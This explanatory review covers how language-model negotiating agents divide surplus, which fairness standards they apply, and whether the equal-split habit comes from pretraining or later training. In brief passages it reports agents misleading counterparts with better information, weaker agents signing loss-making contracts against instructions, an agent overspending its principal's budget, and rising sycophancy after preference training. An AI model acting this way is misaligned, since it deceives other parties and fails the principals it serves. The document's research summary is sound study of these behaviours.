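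A small difference in price can make a large difference to how the surplus is divided. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $520 for a phone and the seller would accept as little as $480. An extra 2 per cent on a price of $500 is $10, which is a quarter of the $40 surplus.

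A difference in ability between two models can make their division more equal. When GPT-5.2 bargained with a copy of itself in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 38 per cent. When GPT-5.2 bought from the weaker GPT-5 mini, it got 52 per cent, and with the roles reversed, GPT-5 mini got only 35 per cent. OpenAI's models tend to favour the seller, and GPT-5.2's greater ability offset that when it was the buyer. The near-equal split is therefore not enough to show that the two models agreed to share equally.

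Capability is a poorer guide when the agents come from different developers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller against the most capable models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Alibaba's model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent as a seller. Gemini's first offers claimed between 82 and 92 per cent, but it ended up near half against a copy of itself. Two agents can therefore split the surplus almost equally because both bargain hard and neither concedes more than the other. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to fair splits, but its buyers got well under half against a copy of the model.

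In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up to Project Deal, employees' agents traded books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions and found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. Each agent was trying to find a book its owner would like, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents divide money.

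Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a newer, larger analysis in which Yale researchers had five leading models bargain with each other to see which came out ahead. This public notice doesn't name the models or give each side's share.

### Can a principal order an agent to get more than half?

Some participants in Project Deal wanted a friendly agent, while others asked for a tough one. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less either.

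These results don't rule out a modest effect. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, and the items sold for so little that a one-dollar difference would matter. But the results are consistent with findings from two other studies. Yadav and colleagues' greedy agents opened with large demands and still ended up with close to half against fair or greedy opponents, and Deng and colleagues' "aggressive" agents settled close to the equal-surplus price.

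One reason may be that models are inclined to concede. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and statistical programs in a game of trading chips. The language models tended to make cautious, concessionary offers. But conceding readily is different from dividing equally, because a model that concedes to everyone will get half only from an opponent that concedes just as much.

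Aggressive bargaining also risks ending without a deal, which the average price of completed deals doesn't capture. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, using prompts written by people from many countries. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

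Telling an agent that it is in a strong position doesn't reliably get it a better price. Shah and colleagues told their models about each side's time pressure and alternatives to the deal. GPT-4o mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions that also included a description of the house, whichever side was stronger. GPT-4.1 mini's prices did vary across those versions, but removing the description, which seems less important, changed them more. Its median fell from between $230,000 and $233,800 to $225,000 in every version, so the seller went from getting at least half of the surplus to getting none.

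Numbers in the prompt that bear directly on the payoff can have more effect. In Liang and Xu's experiment, changing the stated cost of delay moved the average buyer's share from 40 to 71 per cent. A principal can exploit this by misstating the cost to its agent, but making the agent more patient isn't always best. When the buyer's payoff actually shrank by 10 per cent a round, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if their prompt overstated the cost of delay. As sellers, all nine did best on average when given the true number.

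Weaker models may break even a strict limit. In the same study, 36 per cent of GPT-4o mini's negotiations ended in a contract that left one side with a loss, although both agents had instructions to reject such offers. The most capable models made no such contracts when they negotiated with copies of themselves. Stanford HAI describes an agent that negotiated the price of an iPhone down from about $1,000 and bought it for $900, although its principal had hoped to spend $500.

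Models seem more likely to settle near an equal split when they are told to bargain hard than when they differ in information or ability. When information is private, they settle near an equal split mainly if both sides know equally little, and often only on average over many deals. Unequal ability usually moves the price in the stronger agent's favour, unless the weaker agent has the role, buyer or seller, that its model favours. The balance between the agents explains much of this pattern without assuming that they share a commitment to an equal split.

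Experimenters could test for such a commitment by setting the seller's first price themselves. Suppose both agents are told both limits, and the seller opens at $75 in some trials and $95 in others. If the buyer's first offer stays the same, agents that split the difference between the opening offers will settle $10 higher when the seller opens at $95, while agents that split the surplus equally will settle at the same price in both cases.

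## Which kind of equality do models choose when the parties value things differently?

When two agents haggle over a price, each dollar one gains costs the other a dollar, so an equal split of the surplus has one meaning. An equal split can mean several things when the agents divide goods they value differently. People faced a similar problem in Roth's lottery experiments, where they had to choose between equal chances and equal money.

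Suppose two agents share ten units of wood and ten of stone. The first values wood at 9 points per unit and stone at 1, and the second values them the other way around. If they halve both goods, each gets 5 × 9 + 5 × 1 = 50 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 10 × 9 = 90. Both divisions treat the agents alike, but halving leaves each of them with 40 fewer points.

A division has equal quantities if both agents get the same amount of every good. It has equal value, which economists call equitability, if each agent values its own bundle as much as the other agent values its own. It is envy-free if neither agent would rather have the other's bundle. It has the greatest total value if no other division gives the two agents a higher combined value. Halving the wood and stone meets every standard except greatest total value, and giving each agent its preferred good meets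 every standard except equal quantities.

The standards conflict more if the second agent values stone at only 5 per unit.

| Division | Value to first agent | Value to second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Each agent takes its preferred good | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| The same, but the first agent also gives up four units of wood | 54 | 54 | 108 |

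All three divisions are envy-free, but only the first has equal quantities, only the second has the greatest total, and only the third has equal value. Equalizing value lowers the total by 32 points, because the first agent gives up 36 so that the second can gain 4. It also requires the agents to report their values honestly. If the second agent really values stone at 9 but reports 5, it gets the four extra units of wood as compensation for a disadvantage it doesn't have.

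Halving requires no knowledge of anyone's values. Each agent gets half of what it thinks the whole stock is worth, whatever the other agent wants. That makes it a natural convention for strangers, but when their tastes differ, both could do better with a different split.

### Do bargaining agents halve the goods?

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested this with a game in which two agents buy from a common stock of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has its own budget and three private projects. Each project needs a particular mix of resources, and the agent earns a reward each time it completes one. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then buy simultaneously. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, both get nothing. A game lasts four rounds, and the researchers prompt each agent to maximise its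 own total reward.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games against copies of themselves and against each other. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when shown both sides' projects, so a pair that missed the best joint result didn't fail because the arithmetic was too hard.

Both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in only 12.5 per cent of rounds. The rate was 15.9 per cent for Sonnet, 12.7 for Qwen and 10.7 for GPT-5 mini. A round seems to count if the requests matched for just one resource, so the agents may have divided the others unequally.

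In 48.8 per cent of the rounds with identical requests, the agents' combined reward fell short of the highest possible total. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness". They think agents divide equally because it is socially acceptable and saves them the work of finding out what the other side needs.

A suboptimal round isn't necessarily bad for either agent. In one of the published scenarios, each agent has a project worth 9. The first agent's project takes five units of one resource and one of another, and the second agent's takes one unit of the first resource and five of the second. If they split the ten units of each resource equally, both can complete their project and earn 9, for a total of 18. The highest possible total is 19, but to reach it they must accept rewards of 12 and 7, or of 1 and 18. An agent instructed to maximise its own reward has a good reason to refuse the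 smaller share.

Taking turns would solve this problem. If the agents chose rewards of 12 and 7 in three rounds, then 1 and 18 in the fourth, they would earn 37 and 39 over the game, while equal rewards would give them 36 each. But the agents rarely took turns in any scenario. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3 per cent of the time.

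### Does equal division replace asking?

Averaged over all pairings and scenarios, agents missed the highest total in about 48 per cent of rounds, so the 48.8 per cent for rounds with identical requests is about average. This assumes that the 48.8 per cent includes rounds in which the agents asked for more than was available and got nothing. If it excludes them, the comparable figure for all rounds is about 32 per cent, and identical requests are associated with worse results. Even then, something else could cause both, such as a scenario in which the agents' goals conflict.

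Better evidence comes from 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which each agent's prompt included the other's projects. Once agents knew what the other side needed, the share of rounds with both identical requests and a suboptimal result fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent, which supports part of Yao and colleagues' explanation. But they reached the highest total no more often than before (50.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 52.9), so equal division can't have been the main obstacle. Agents with full information often agreed on a plan early and then stuck to it even when it was poor.

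The transcripts contain little evidence that agents failed because they kept quiet about their needs. According to a language model's labels, agents volunteered information about their projects in 59.8 per cent of suboptimal rounds and 53.0 per cent of optimal ones. These figures cover all rounds, so agents that made identical requests may have shared less. Agents appealed to fairness in 23.6 per cent of suboptimal rounds and 11.9 per cent of optimal ones. This is consistent with agents using fairness as a shortcut, but they may also appeal to it more when their goals conflict, and such conflict makes the highest total harder to reach anyway.

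Models don't seem to halve resources by default when they can't talk, even though that is when they know least about each other. When copies of the same model played without messages in the most competitive scenarios, their combined requests exceeded the stock in 78 per cent of rounds. This can only happen if at least one agent asks for more than half of some resource. Conversation cut the figure to about 30 per cent. Models may be more likely to arrive at halving in conversation, where an even division is easy to propose and hard to object to.

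### What happens when researchers measure value and envy?

Counting units doesn't show how much each agent values its share. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had models negotiate over items that each side valued differently. They measured welfare (the value the agents get) and envy-freeness, and compared nine versions of language models against agents trained by reinforcement learning and against simple fixed strategies.

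Smithline and colleagues treated the choice of agent as a game in its own right, a meta-game, and looked for an equilibrium of it. Each principal picks an agent, and the experiments measure how well each agent does against the others. A third measure, regret, is how much a principal could gain by switching agents. This method matters because a generous agent may produce high welfare and little envy against a copy of itself, but a principal won't want to use it if other agents exploit it.

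OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. The OpenAI models' results could come from aiming for fairness, or from trading well and not giving in. Envy-freeness can't distinguish these explanations, because an agent that gets the items it wants won't envy the other side, whether or not it aims for fairness.

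Newer models don't necessarily divide value more equally as they get better at creating it. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, including games of dividing items. More capable models increased the value the group achieved, but they also took more from weaker counterparts. In the wood-and-stone example, a capable agent might discover that the two sides want different goods and then also demand some of the good the other side prefers.

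### What do models choose when they divide things for other people?

A bargaining agent may accept an unequal division because it can't get a better one. To find out what models consider fair, researchers can ask them to divide things between other people. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people. They gave each model each problem 100 times.

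One problem has three people, three indivisible goods and 5 units of money. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets good 1, the second good 2 and the third good 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person makes all three shares worth 45. But the third person would prefer good 1, which is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes that envy but leaves the shares worth 45, 40 and 50.

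People preferred equal value. They proposed the equal-value solution in 55.1 per cent of their answers and the other in 12.7 per cent. GPT-4o proposed the equal-value solution 8 per cent of the time, Gemini 2 per cent, and the other two models never. In another problem, without money, 32.6 per cent of people chose the only division with perfectly equal value, while the four models chose it in one of their 400 answers. The models more often produced envy-free divisions, or ones that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

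When Hosseini and Khanna instead gave the four models a short menu of divisions, GPT-4o chose the one with equal value more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it. GPT-4o and Claude seem to favour equal value when it is on the menu but have trouble finding it themselves. Judging from the models' explanations, the likely reason is that they often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued each one highly, which rarely leads to equal value.

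Models sometimes chose equal quantities over equal value. In problems where people had the same values but money was needed to balance unequal goods, every model except GPT-4o divided the money equally, which left the original inequality in place.

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026), a much larger study, also found that models don't prioritise equality when asked to be fair. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on randomly generated problems. The models' divisions achieved between 92 and 94 per cent of the greatest possible total value, but did badly on a relaxed form of envy-freeness, which allows one person to envy another only if removing one item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Claude averaged 36 per cent, GPT-4o 35 and Gemini 17, where 100 means fully meeting this standard. A standard algorithm that maximises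 the product of everyone's values scored 100 and still achieved 86 per cent of the greatest total.

The word "fair" may have contributed to the problem. When Cookson and colleagues presented the relaxed standard as a purely mathematical task, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer gave it up for a higher total in the same way. A principal who wants a particular kind of equality should probably state it as a formula.

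These results can't show how the same models would bargain. An outside allocator sees everyone's values, needs no one's consent, gains nothing from any division, and can consider every division before choosing. A bargaining agent usually knows only its own values, has a principal to serve, and must propose something the other side will accept. Hosseini and Khanna also found that giving a model a personal stake changed its choices, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it. People chose much the same division with or without a stake.

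### What does a model accept for itself?

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, moved closer to bargaining by giving models a share and asking whether they found it acceptable. Each model played one of four people who had divided ten items, and answered the same questions as 150 human participants. In one example, all ten items together are worth $236 to the model, and its own share is worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, which would be $59, but the model might still prefer another person's bundle.

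Models were much harder to satisfy than people. When participants could see only their own bundle, people accepted 80 per cent of shares that were about a quarter of the total or came near it by one of three standards. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33 per cent. When participants could also see how the other items were divided, people accepted 86 per cent and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 per cent. Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and almost every other kind less often. An envy-free division of indivisible items may not exist, so an agent that insists on one in bargaining could turn down a deal that its principal would gladly have taken.

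When the models knew the other side's values and could swap bundles, each chose a mutually beneficial swap in more than 80 per cent of the cases where one was available, compared with under 50 per cent for people. But most models never made a swap that helped someone else and left them worse off, while a substantial fraction of people did. An agent holding five units each of wood and stone might therefore accept a trade that gave it only the good it preferred, if someone offered it. As with Hosseini and Khanna's menus, models seem to recognise a better division more easily than they come up with one.

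No single standard explains the models' answers. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A principal could therefore change the standard an agent applies by changing the question. But the models judged finished divisions rather than negotiating, so they may use other standards when they make and answer offers.

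### Can two agents follow the same rule and still fail to trade?

Agents can agree on the kind of equality they want and still disagree about what something is worth. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a seller's agent that sets a price and a buyer's agent that accepts or refuses it. Neither agent knows exactly what the product is worth to the buyer, and they have different information about it.

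Let s be the seller's agent's estimate of that value and b the buyer's agent's estimate. The seller's rule is to leave the buyer a share η of the value, so its agent asks for (1 − η)s. The buyer's rule is to keep at least a share σ, so its agent pays no more than (1 − σ)b. They trade only if

(1 − η)s ≤ (1 − σ)b.

Suppose both principals choose equal shares, so η and σ are both one half. The rule ignores the seller's costs, so the product's whole value counts as surplus. If the seller's agent thinks the product is worth $120 to the buyer, it asks for $60. If the buyer's agent thinks it is worth $100, it will pay at most $50. The trade fails even though both agents followed the same fair rule and, by the buyer's agent's estimate, the buyer would have gained at any price below $100. If the estimates were reversed, the seller's agent would ask for $50, the buyer's agent would be willing to pay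 $60, and they would trade.

With equal shares, the trade fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's, however small the difference. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all trades fail. If the agents are slightly flexible, so that the seller's agent leaves the buyer 55 per cent and the buyer's agent accepts as little as 45, they can trade as long as the seller's estimate is no more than about 22 per cent higher (0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22).

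The agents disagree about the value, not the rule, so proving that the seller's agent followed its rule wouldn't solve the problem. Xie shows that evidence about the seller's information can help, since the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate when it learns why the seller's is high. But the evidence has to be credible, because agents with better information have used it to mislead the other side in haggling experiments.

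The model assumes that principals fix their agents' rules in advance and that the agents can't depart from them. Language models that exchange offers have more freedom. Two agents that started at $60 and $50 could settle on the midpoint of $55 without agreeing on what the product was worth. Meeting in the middle, like halving a pile of wood, requires only numbers that both sides can see. That gives agents a practical reason to use such rules even when neither divides the value equally.

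## Does the habit come from pretraining or from later training?

A model may have learned to propose equal splits, which are easy to propose and need no private information, from ordinary human text or from later training as an assistant. It may also be recalling a famous experiment that it recognises in the prompt.

When a model recalls the result of an experiment, that knowledge also comes mostly from pretraining, but from academic reports rather than ordinary examples of people dividing things. This matters to a principal because a model that only recalls experiments may divide equally in a laboratory game and behave quite differently when it buys office chairs.

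| Source of the habit | Base model | Aligned model | Unfamiliar game | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human text | Already tends to divide equally | Keeps the habit to some extent | Divides equally where people would | Offers differ where speakers' customs differ |
| Later training | Little or no tendency | Clear tendency | Divides equally even where people would not | Similar offers, if the training carries over |
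| Recalled experiments | Repeats known results if it recognises the game | Does the same, perhaps more reliably | No tendency, or the old answer despite new payoffs | Stronger where more text describes the experiments |

The habit could also come from both. A model might learn from pretraining text how people divide money, and learn only in later training to divide it that way itself. Models from different developers behave differently, and some offer more than half, which hints that later training plays a part. But this isn't strong evidence, because developers also use different pretraining text.

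### Do base models know how people bargain?

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with aligned models from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. Of these decisions, 1,788 came from alternating-offers bargaining and 1,182 from price negotiations. The rest came from a game in which buyers decide whether to trust a seller and from repeated games with two options per player.

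Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and everything that had happened up to the person's decision, then measured the probability it gave to each possible answer coming next. If it gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, they counted this as a two-thirds chance of acceptance. They correlated these predictions with what people did, and the model in each pair with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people even moderately well.

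Base models beat aligned models in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining and 25 of 26 in price negotiation. They still won about five times as often when both received identical prompts, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. But aligned models did better when there was no history to take into account.

| Decisions to predict | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
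|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-shot games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that later training moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. Raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, but people who bargain for several rounds also bluff and retaliate. People have less opportunity to do this in a single encounter, and they stay closer to what theory recommends. Consistent with this, predictions in the one-shot games correlated with the Nash equilibrium at an average of 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. The correlation for people's actual choices was 0.62.

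"How people ought to behave" could mean what raters consider fair, which in the ultimatum game may be offering half, or what game theory recommends, which is offering almost nothing. The evidence from one-shot games is about how closely models follow game theory, so it doesn't show that later training pushes them towards equal division.

A model that predicts people's decisions well won't necessarily make the same decisions itself. It might correctly predict that a person will refuse $20 out of $100, then accept $20 when it bargains for its own principal. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that a model that played the equilibrium perfectly would predict people poorly, because they often depart from it. Their bargaining data also contain only decisions to accept or refuse, so the data don't show what a base model would offer.

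Even as a measure of prediction, correlation does not show whether the predicted rates are too high or too low overall. Suppose people accept three different offers 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and a model predicts 45, 30 and 15. The correlation is perfect, although the model expects people to accept only half as often as they do. A base model can therefore come out ahead in the comparison by ranking decisions correctly while being badly wrong about how often people accept offers.

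These results show that base models have learned a good deal about how people respond to offers as a negotiation goes on. A model would need this knowledge to get the convention from human text, but it would also have to follow the convention when making its own offers.

### What happens inside a model that gives away half?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small aligned model from Meta, as it divided $100 in the dictator game. The model gave away 46.4 per cent on average, compared with about 28 per cent for people. Describing it as "selfish" in the prompt lowered the average to 22.1 per cent, while describing it as "generous" raised the average only to 49.1 per cent, just under an even split.

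Zhang and colleagues calculated these averages from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely answers. The model would average 46.4 if it gave $50 with a probability of 92.8 per cent and nothing otherwise, so that average doesn't mean that it usually gave $46.

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces thousands of numbers in which many signals overlap. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into a small number of "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers picked the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one, and checked that each still did so when they changed the wording or the sum.

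They then examined which words each feature made the model more likely to produce. Some features promoted "split" and "equal", while others promoted "zero" and "minimal". They labelled about a third of the features they could link to a strategy as fairness and the rest as self-interest. The fairness label is rather broad, because its word list includes "middle", "40" and "60", and one of their examples promotes "intermediate" and "middle". The fairness features could therefore reflect a preference for central numbers as much as the idea of equal shares.

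To test whether the features affect the choice, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large random set of features they had not classified. Replacing features linked to emotional words had little effect.

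They also changed the model's behaviour without describing any character in the prompt. If h is the pattern of numbers in a layer and f is the difference that the chosen features make between the generous and selfish prompts, the altered pattern is

h′ = h + αf.

A positive α moved gifts towards half, and a negative α moved them towards zero. In the ultimatum game, the same change with a positive α raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept.

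That last result doesn't look like altruism, since a more generous responder would accept less. A tendency towards equal division would explain both effects, because it would make the model offer more as a proposer and demand more as a responder. A general tendency to choose middling numbers would also explain both. Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect on three numerical puzzles, but those puzzles, unlike a division, have correct answers.

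These experiments show that the features can change how the model divides money in more than one game. They can't show when the model acquired the habit, because Zhang and colleagues tested only the aligned version. The features might have formed in pretraining and already guided the base model's choices, or they might have formed then but begun to affect the model's own choices only after later training. Repeating the experiments on the base version of the same Llama model would help distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues also selected the features by comparing a generous character with a selfish one, so other features may explain why the model gives nearly half when the prompt describes no character.

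### Is the model recalling an experiment?

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that in many experiments of this kind a model may simply recognise the game. One prompt they discuss opens by telling the model it is in a public goods game, a standard experiment where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Disguising a game may not help much. In a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar, shortening the name to "Bar" didn't change the models' behaviour, but Anagnou and Salge note that the models could still have recognised the problem's structure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly cautions that its ultimatum game results may reflect how often the training data describe the game.

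Changing the payoffs is a better test than changing the name. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gave 12 models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, in a version of the ultimatum game that pays responders 40 points for refusing. A responder that maximizes its points should refuse any offer below 40.

Only one model reliably chose the larger payoff, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one of the 12 trained to reason at length. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it with 7 and 3 points fewer than refusing would have. In the ordinary game, people start to refuse when offers fall to about a third of the total, so this model may have been recalling the human result. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Recall doesn't explain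 that, because people rarely accept such low offers.

These results concern responders and are weaker evidence about why proposers offer half. In the ordinary version of the game, seven of the 12 models offered between 47 and 51 per cent on average. Only one averaged close enough to the human figure of 40 per cent to pass the study's test. Models that had memorised the average human offer should have come closer to it, though they might instead have memorised that half is the most common offer.

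The dictator game provides better evidence against simple recall. A model that repeated the average from human experiments would give about 28 per cent, and one that repeated the textbook solution would give nothing. Llama gave 46.4 per cent, which is closer to what people say they would give when no real money is at stake. Models have also learned the textbook solution. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), telling a version of GPT-3 to act as a game theorist sharply reduced its equal offers in the dictator game, so its usual answer wasn't the only one it could produce.

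Models' behaviour also depends on how a game is described. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, with the same payoffs but different settings and styles. They fitted a simple rule to a model's choices in some versions and checked how well it described the model's choices in another. On their scale, 0 means the rule works as well as one fitted to the new version, and 1 is the worst possible mismatch. The mismatch averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. Asking the models to reason first made the mismatch in the ultimatum game worse.

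So a model that divides equally in one story may not do so in another, even when the money is the same. We would expect this if models recognised the game by its wording. But human conventions depend on context too. In Roth's experiments, people treated unequal prizes in money differently from unequal prizes in chips. And because every version still set out the same game, Dong and colleagues didn't test what models do in a game they can't recognise.

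Tasks that don't resemble an experiment avoid much of this problem. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a firm telling its purchasing agent to "get a good deal", without assigning points to the outcome. The Claude agents that haggled over a folding bicycle in Project Deal had a similar task, and one of them still proposed splitting the difference. That proposal probably didn't come from an experiment, but ordinary text contains many examples of people settling a price this way.

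### Do models divide differently in other languages?

If models learn from human text how to divide a sum, their offers might differ between languages. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic play the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. They ran 360 games in each language, each between two different models. The games usually lasted more than one turn, unlike the standard ultimatum game.

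| Language | Average first offer, per cent | Games ending in agreement, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7 |

Offers in three of the languages were within two points of each other, but offers in Punjabi were clearly lower. They remained the lowest when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction about language or wrote it in the language's own script. When the same models haggled over a price, the buyer got between 59 and 64 per cent of the surplus, and the differences between languages were not significant.

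Sinha and colleagues didn't compare the models with people who speak these languages, so their study doesn't show that the Punjabi result comes from Punjabi customs. The models may have been worse at bargaining in Punjabi because they had less Punjabi text to learn from. The rules of the game were in English throughout, which could have made offers in different languages more alike. The similarity between the other three languages is equally consistent with later training that carries over from one language to another and with half being a common division in all of them.

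### At what stage do similar habits appear?

The most direct approach is to save a model at several points during training and have each version divide money. None of the studies here does this, but some follow related habits through training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages in each of seven families of open models: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven games with each other for 200 rounds. None of the games involved dividing a fixed sum, but in several a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the others.

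Later training made the models cooperate less. When players could see the last 40 rounds and the payoffs most favoured cooperation, base models contributed to a shared pot 60 per cent of the time. This fell to 43 per cent after fine-tuning and 42 per cent after the final stage of training. In a game where players could donate to each other, the rates were 54, 16 and 12 per cent.

This fall in donations is the opposite of what we would expect if training as an assistant simply made models nicer. However, the base models may not have been generous to begin with. They donated 53 or 54 per cent of the time whatever the payoffs were, about as often as a player choosing at random between two options would. The fall could partly mean that the trained models had started to respond to the incentives.

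Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. Both do well if both claim a lot, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. Average claims rose from about 40 per cent of the permitted range in base models to 67 per cent after fine-tuning, then fell to 63. The direction of the change therefore depends on the game, so we can't assume later training makes models either more or less willing to share.

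In these games, most of the change had happened by the end of fine-tuning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly finds that differences in how two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, make risky choices probably began with fine-tuning, and that the later stages had no systematic effect.

Agreeableness seems to come from later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or telling users what they want to hear, more than doubled after direct preference optimisation. In this stage, the developer trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In 125,000 of OLMo's pairs, the better answer came from a larger model and the worse one from a much smaller model, and no person had rated either. If equal division appeared at the same stage, it wouldn't necessarily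 reflect what human raters liked.

Later training can also weaken a human habit. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models read several wrong answers, supposedly from other participants, and often switched to the majority's answer. Fine-tuning reduced this conformity, sharply in two of the four model families they discuss. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the conformity probably came from pretraining, and call it an "emulated regularity". Social pressure helps sustain conformity in people, but the models conformed even though nobody could reward or punish them. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing base and fine-tuned models in settings where agents can reward or punish each other, to see how training changes conformity. Researchers could make the same comparison for equal division, which may be a habit of the same kind.

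### Could researchers remove the convention from the training text?

Researchers can test the role of training text directly by changing it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about people who use AI. The sets covered the same 1,625 situations and differed only in the users' main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. Copies trained on documents about helpful users sent more money to a stranger in the trust game, where the amount sent triples and the stranger may return some of it. In a repeat with another model, the average amount sent was $3.40 out of $10 after training on helpful users and $1.10 after training on exploitative ones. The Qwen copies trained on helpful users also gave more to an AI user in a dictator game, although results for the copies trained on exploitative users varied a lot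 between training runs.

Text alone can therefore change how much a model gives, without anybody rating its answers. But Kumar and colleagues added their documents to a model that had already finished training, so their results don't show where its original habits came from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models that were pretrained on different material about AI and then received identical later training. The models pretrained on favourable material still behaved better, so later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned from its pretraining text.

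A similar experiment could separate the explanations for equal division. Researchers would train several small models from scratch, each on a different version of the same text:

- the complete text;
- the text without reports of bargaining experiments or lessons in game theory;
- the text without ordinary scenes of sharing, haggling and compromise;
- the text without an equal amount of unrelated material, to check that losing data doesn't change the result by itself.

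The researchers would then give every model the same later training. They would have the models divide money with each other before and after it, both in the standard games and in ordinary business tasks. If the habit comes from reports of experiments, removing those reports should reduce equal splits in the standard games but not in the business tasks. If it comes from everyday examples, removing those should reduce equal splits in both. If it comes from later training, equal splits should be rare in every model before that training and common afterwards, whichever text the researchers removed. The researchers could also train another set of models on the complete pretraining text but leave out of later training any examples that favour fairness or generosity.

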